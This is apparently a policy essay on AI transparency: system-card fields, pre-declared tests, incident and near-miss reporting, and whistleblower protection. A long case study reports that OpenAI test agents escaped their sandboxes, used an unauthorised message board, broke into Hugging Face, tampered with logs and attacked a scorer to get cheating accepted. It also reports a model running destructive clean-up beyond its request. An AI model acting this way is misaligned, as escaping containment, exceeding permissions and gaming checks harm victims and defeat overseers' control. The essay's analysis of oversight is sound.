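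A developer can also fill in a template without thinking. Dhar and colleagues warn of "compliance washing", in which a company satisfies a rule by disclosing something incomplete or flattering. Open-ended fields are the easiest to pad. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of their 20 reports acknowledged limitations, but usually in general terms not tied to particular choices. A field that requires a number, a date or a version is harder to fill in vaguely, and a false answer is easier to disprove.

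The invented entry is under 200 words, so fifty entries of that length would total fewer than 10,000 words and fit in an appendix to a 120-page system card. Finishing the planned runs in time is a bigger burden than the added length.

The strongest objection is that AI tests go out of date. A test that was hard in March may be too easy by June, and staff may discover a danger that nobody planned to look for. A binding plan could leave them running useless tests or discourage them from exploring. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following rigid thresholds. They ask only that developers publish in advance an indicative list of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected, and developers could revise this list later.

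Medicine allows researchers to make changes if they declare them. The COMPare team counted a switched outcome as correctly reported if the researchers disclosed the switch. The team also added two measures at the end of its own study and disclosed that it had. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have moved from ten tries per task to one, but it would have had to list the change and explain it beside the result.

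These objections apply least to the dated list of planned tests, the failure threshold, the exact model version and its active safeguards, the number of runs and failures, the list of deviations, and a mark wherever the developer has redacted something. These fields are short, give little help to attackers, and allow for change. Elicitation should be only partly public, with developers publishing the hours and testers involved and giving the methods to an outsider. Sample questions and written justifications are still worth including, but a regulator would find it harder to show that a developer had filled in those fields badly.

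## Can incidents and insiders reveal what a report omitted?

A developer benefits from leaving a failure out of a system card only if nobody else reveals it. Suppose that admitting a failure would cost the developer $2 million in bad publicity and lawsuits, but that hiding it would cost $5 million if outsiders found out. Silence is cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is below 40%. If an accident has a 20% chance of exposing the failure and an employee has a 30% chance of doing so, neither risk alone makes reporting the cheaper choice. But if the two are independent, the combined chance is 44% (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), and the developer does better to admit the failure.

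### What OpenAI said before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had publicly described its testing and safeguards shortly before, so outsiders can compare those descriptions with what came out later.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers a family of models led by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated the models High in cybersecurity but below Critical. In its tests, they could not complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. The card also describes security controls, including limits on outgoing network traffic, monitoring and internal security teams. OpenAI presented these as protection against adversaries who might steal its models or customer data, which is a different problem from containing a model during a test.

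OpenAI was fairly open about Sol's behavior. It warned that Sol was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user asked for, though it said the rates were low. In one example from inside the company, Sol ran a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines the user had not named.

In its own review of Sol, published on 26 June, METR (2026) detected more cheating than by any public model it had tested in the same way. It was still somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught misbehaviour and that the company had shared the incidents. METR added that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade the monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

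### What came out afterwards

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. The table combines its dates with those of the earlier documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal service; METR publishes its review of Sol |
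| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After the service fails, staff discover that agents have compromised it and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July | Date of the GPT-5.6 system card |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
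| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert and connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part |

METR's favourable remark about monitoring came one day before staff traced an alert to the agents and let the test continue. OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. It also said that the leaders who handled the compromise on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. The economic models of disclosure assume that a seller knows its own results, but in a large company the people who approve a report may not know what a colleague saw six weeks earlier. They can then leave out a failure without deciding to hide it.

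The attack doesn't prove that the system card was false. An unreleased research model drove most of it, and Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so it had no release to write a card for. Under SB 53, the risks of using such a model internally belong in the confidential summaries that developers send to the state. Even someone who read every system card carefully would have had little warning about the model that did most of the damage.

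OpenAI's documents also seem inconsistent about scoring. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to the system card, a model passes a task only if an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's internal version did not check which flaw the model used. The two documents may describe different set-ups, since the card reports 869 tasks and the later post reports 898. If they describe the same one, some of the successes reported in the card could have come from cheating.

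How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR estimated the length of software tasks that Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

### What the outside investigators could check

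The investigation by METR and Redwood Research changed the public account of the attack. About 700 agents took part, not the one or two people had believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators told Forlini (2026) that the agents could already produce the test's answers, though media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal them. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

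The investigators could say much less about OpenAI's own conduct. Their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, and almost all their data came from 7–13 July. That period began two days after staff found the compromised service, so the public account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, lists other questions outside the agreement, including whether the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI had investigated itself properly. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

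The three investigators also had only six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts to analyse. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that output from the AI agents they used for the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident". These limits make the investigation better evidence of how the agents in the transcripts generally behaved than of how often any particular thing happened.

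Hugging Face could provide evidence outside OpenAI's control. On 29 July it published its own account, with code and other evidence from its systems. Forlini found this account noticeably more technical than OpenAI's, and noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They might have disclosed this anyway, but the attack gave them a reason to search their records and made it riskier to withhold what they found.

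### Who has to report an incident?

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the events of May and June, which hurt nobody. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report even the Hugging Face attack. That attack also injured nobody, so the duty would depend on the Act's exception for models that deceive their developer. The agents tried to tamper with records of their actions, but the investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

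A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching an airport near Washington, DC, narrowly avoided hitting a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA jet on the same approach hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died. OpenAI had several near misses before July, and reports of them could have alerted other developers running similar tests.

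A duty to report near misses would produce many reports only if staff recognized them and felt safe reporting them. In 2012, for example, the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events in which Medicare patients suffered harm. Often the staff had not thought they should report the event. OpenAI's responders made a similar judgement on 27 June when they advised that the test could continue.

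The prospect of a fine also discourages voluntary incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examined reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care. Few systems are designed both to help an industry learn and to hold companies responsible, because fear of fines would reduce voluntary reporting. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

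*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes that developers at first be required to report only narrowly defined, severe events, and be able to report lesser ones voluntarily. It argues that a broad or vague duty could discourage companies from taking part or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommends starting with a narrow set of harms and combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users.

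A narrow reporting duty is easier to enforce, but it lets developers choose whether to report near misses. The EPA's experience with self-reporting suggests that companies would mostly report minor problems. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. A compulsory log would help even if it stayed private, because an auditor could compare it with the developer's reports.

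### How pilots report their own mistakes

The TWA crash led the US government to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first ran a reporting scheme itself in 1975, but pilots didn't trust it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the FAA continued to pay for the work.

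A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call the worker for more detail. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the worker and put the anonymous account in a public database. If a report points to an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

In return, pilots get limited immunity for unintentional violations they report within ten days. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it does not fine them or suspend their licence. Pilots lose this protection if the violation involved a crime or an accident, if it showed they were unfit to fly, or if the FAA had found them in violation during the previous five years.

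Reports about crimes and accidents lose their confidentiality, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects roughly 100,000 reports a year, but nobody can use them to calculate how often something happens. Reporting is voluntary, NASA does not verify most accounts, and people have more reason to report when they fear a penalty. Suppose pilots have 1,000 near-collisions in one year and report 10% of them, then have 800 the next year and report 15%. The number of reports rises from 100 to 120 even though there were fewer near-collisions. The database can show that a hazard exists and how it arises, but its counts are at best a minimum for how often the hazard occurs.

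An AI version would need different protections. A software engineer has no licence to lose and rarely faces a personal fine, so immunity from the regulator would help little and protection from the employer would matter more. Removing names would also do less to hide the company involved, because only a few companies train the largest models. Anyone who read an anonymous account of hundreds of agents attacking another company in July 2026 would have known it was about OpenAI.

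### Who may blow the whistle?

SB 53 protects AI developers' employees who report problems, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague in a covered job who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

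Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons.

The Act does not cover reports to journalists, the public or outside evaluators. It also excludes contractors and staff in other jobs, though an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a manager.

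These limits matter for omitted tests. Suppose an engineer ran a bioweapons test, the model did alarmingly well, and the system card left out the result. If the omission made the card misleading, or if the developer had promised in its framework to publish the result, the engineer could report a likely violation. If neither was true, the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger itself was specific and substantial. A test that failed because of weak elicitation, or that managers cancelled, would be even harder to fit into either category. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had already suggested that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of risky conduct even where it breaks no law.

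European protection broadened on 2 August 2026, when the EU's general whistleblower rules began to apply to breaches of the AI Act. The rules cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. A person may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But the rules require a suspected breach of the law, so they would not cover an omission that the AI Act permits.

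Contracts can keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. SB 53 would now make such an agreement unenforceable against a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, but it gives no similar protection to one who gives an interview to a reporter.

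### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had broken policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Both had written about monitoring AI models' reasoning, and OpenAI cites their work in the GPT-5.6 system card.

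Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to the dismissed employees and to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this description. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing contracts with them.

Both explanations for the dismissals could be true, because an employee who tells an evaluator something useful may well break a confidentiality rule. To tell whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule or punished the employees for their contact with evaluators, outsiders would need to know what the employees shared, with whom, and how OpenAI treats similar breaches that don't involve evaluators.

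SB 53 might not help Balesni and Korbak even if they are right, because the Act does not protect disclosures to evaluators. They would have a stronger case if they had also raised a covered concern with a manager or the government and could show that this contributed to their dismissal.

The dismissals could discourage other staff whichever account is true. An employee unsure whether a conversation with an evaluator is allowed now has good reason to avoid it. Clear written permission would reduce that fear, but the terms OpenAI agreed with its embedded evaluators in November still let the company decide which employees they may interview.

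### What each route can catch

An incident can reveal a failure that has already happened, especially if a victim has evidence of it. It is much less likely to reveal a bad test result. If a developer runs a bioweapons test, dislikes the score and leaves it out of the system card, there may be no accident for years, or the first one may be a catastrophe.

An employee can reveal an omitted result before anyone is hurt. Staff know which tests they ran, how many times, and which ones managers cancelled, so they can say how many tests were run in total when a system card doesn't. But an employee may have seen only part of the work and may misjudge why managers left something out. The regulator would still need the test records to confirm the claim.

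Comparing the two kinds of report gives some idea of how much is missing from both. Suppose a regulator receives 50 incident reports from a developer and 40 from its employees, and 20 incidents are on both lists. The developer reported half of the incidents that the employees reported. If it also reported half of all incidents, the true total is about 100, and 30 of them are on neither list. This estimate works only if the lists are independent. If both groups mostly report the conspicuous incidents, the true total is higher than 100.

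Aviation already collects overlapping reports from different sources. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. A wildlife collision is easier to recognize than misbehavior by an AI agent, so AI developers would probably capture a much smaller share of incidents at first.
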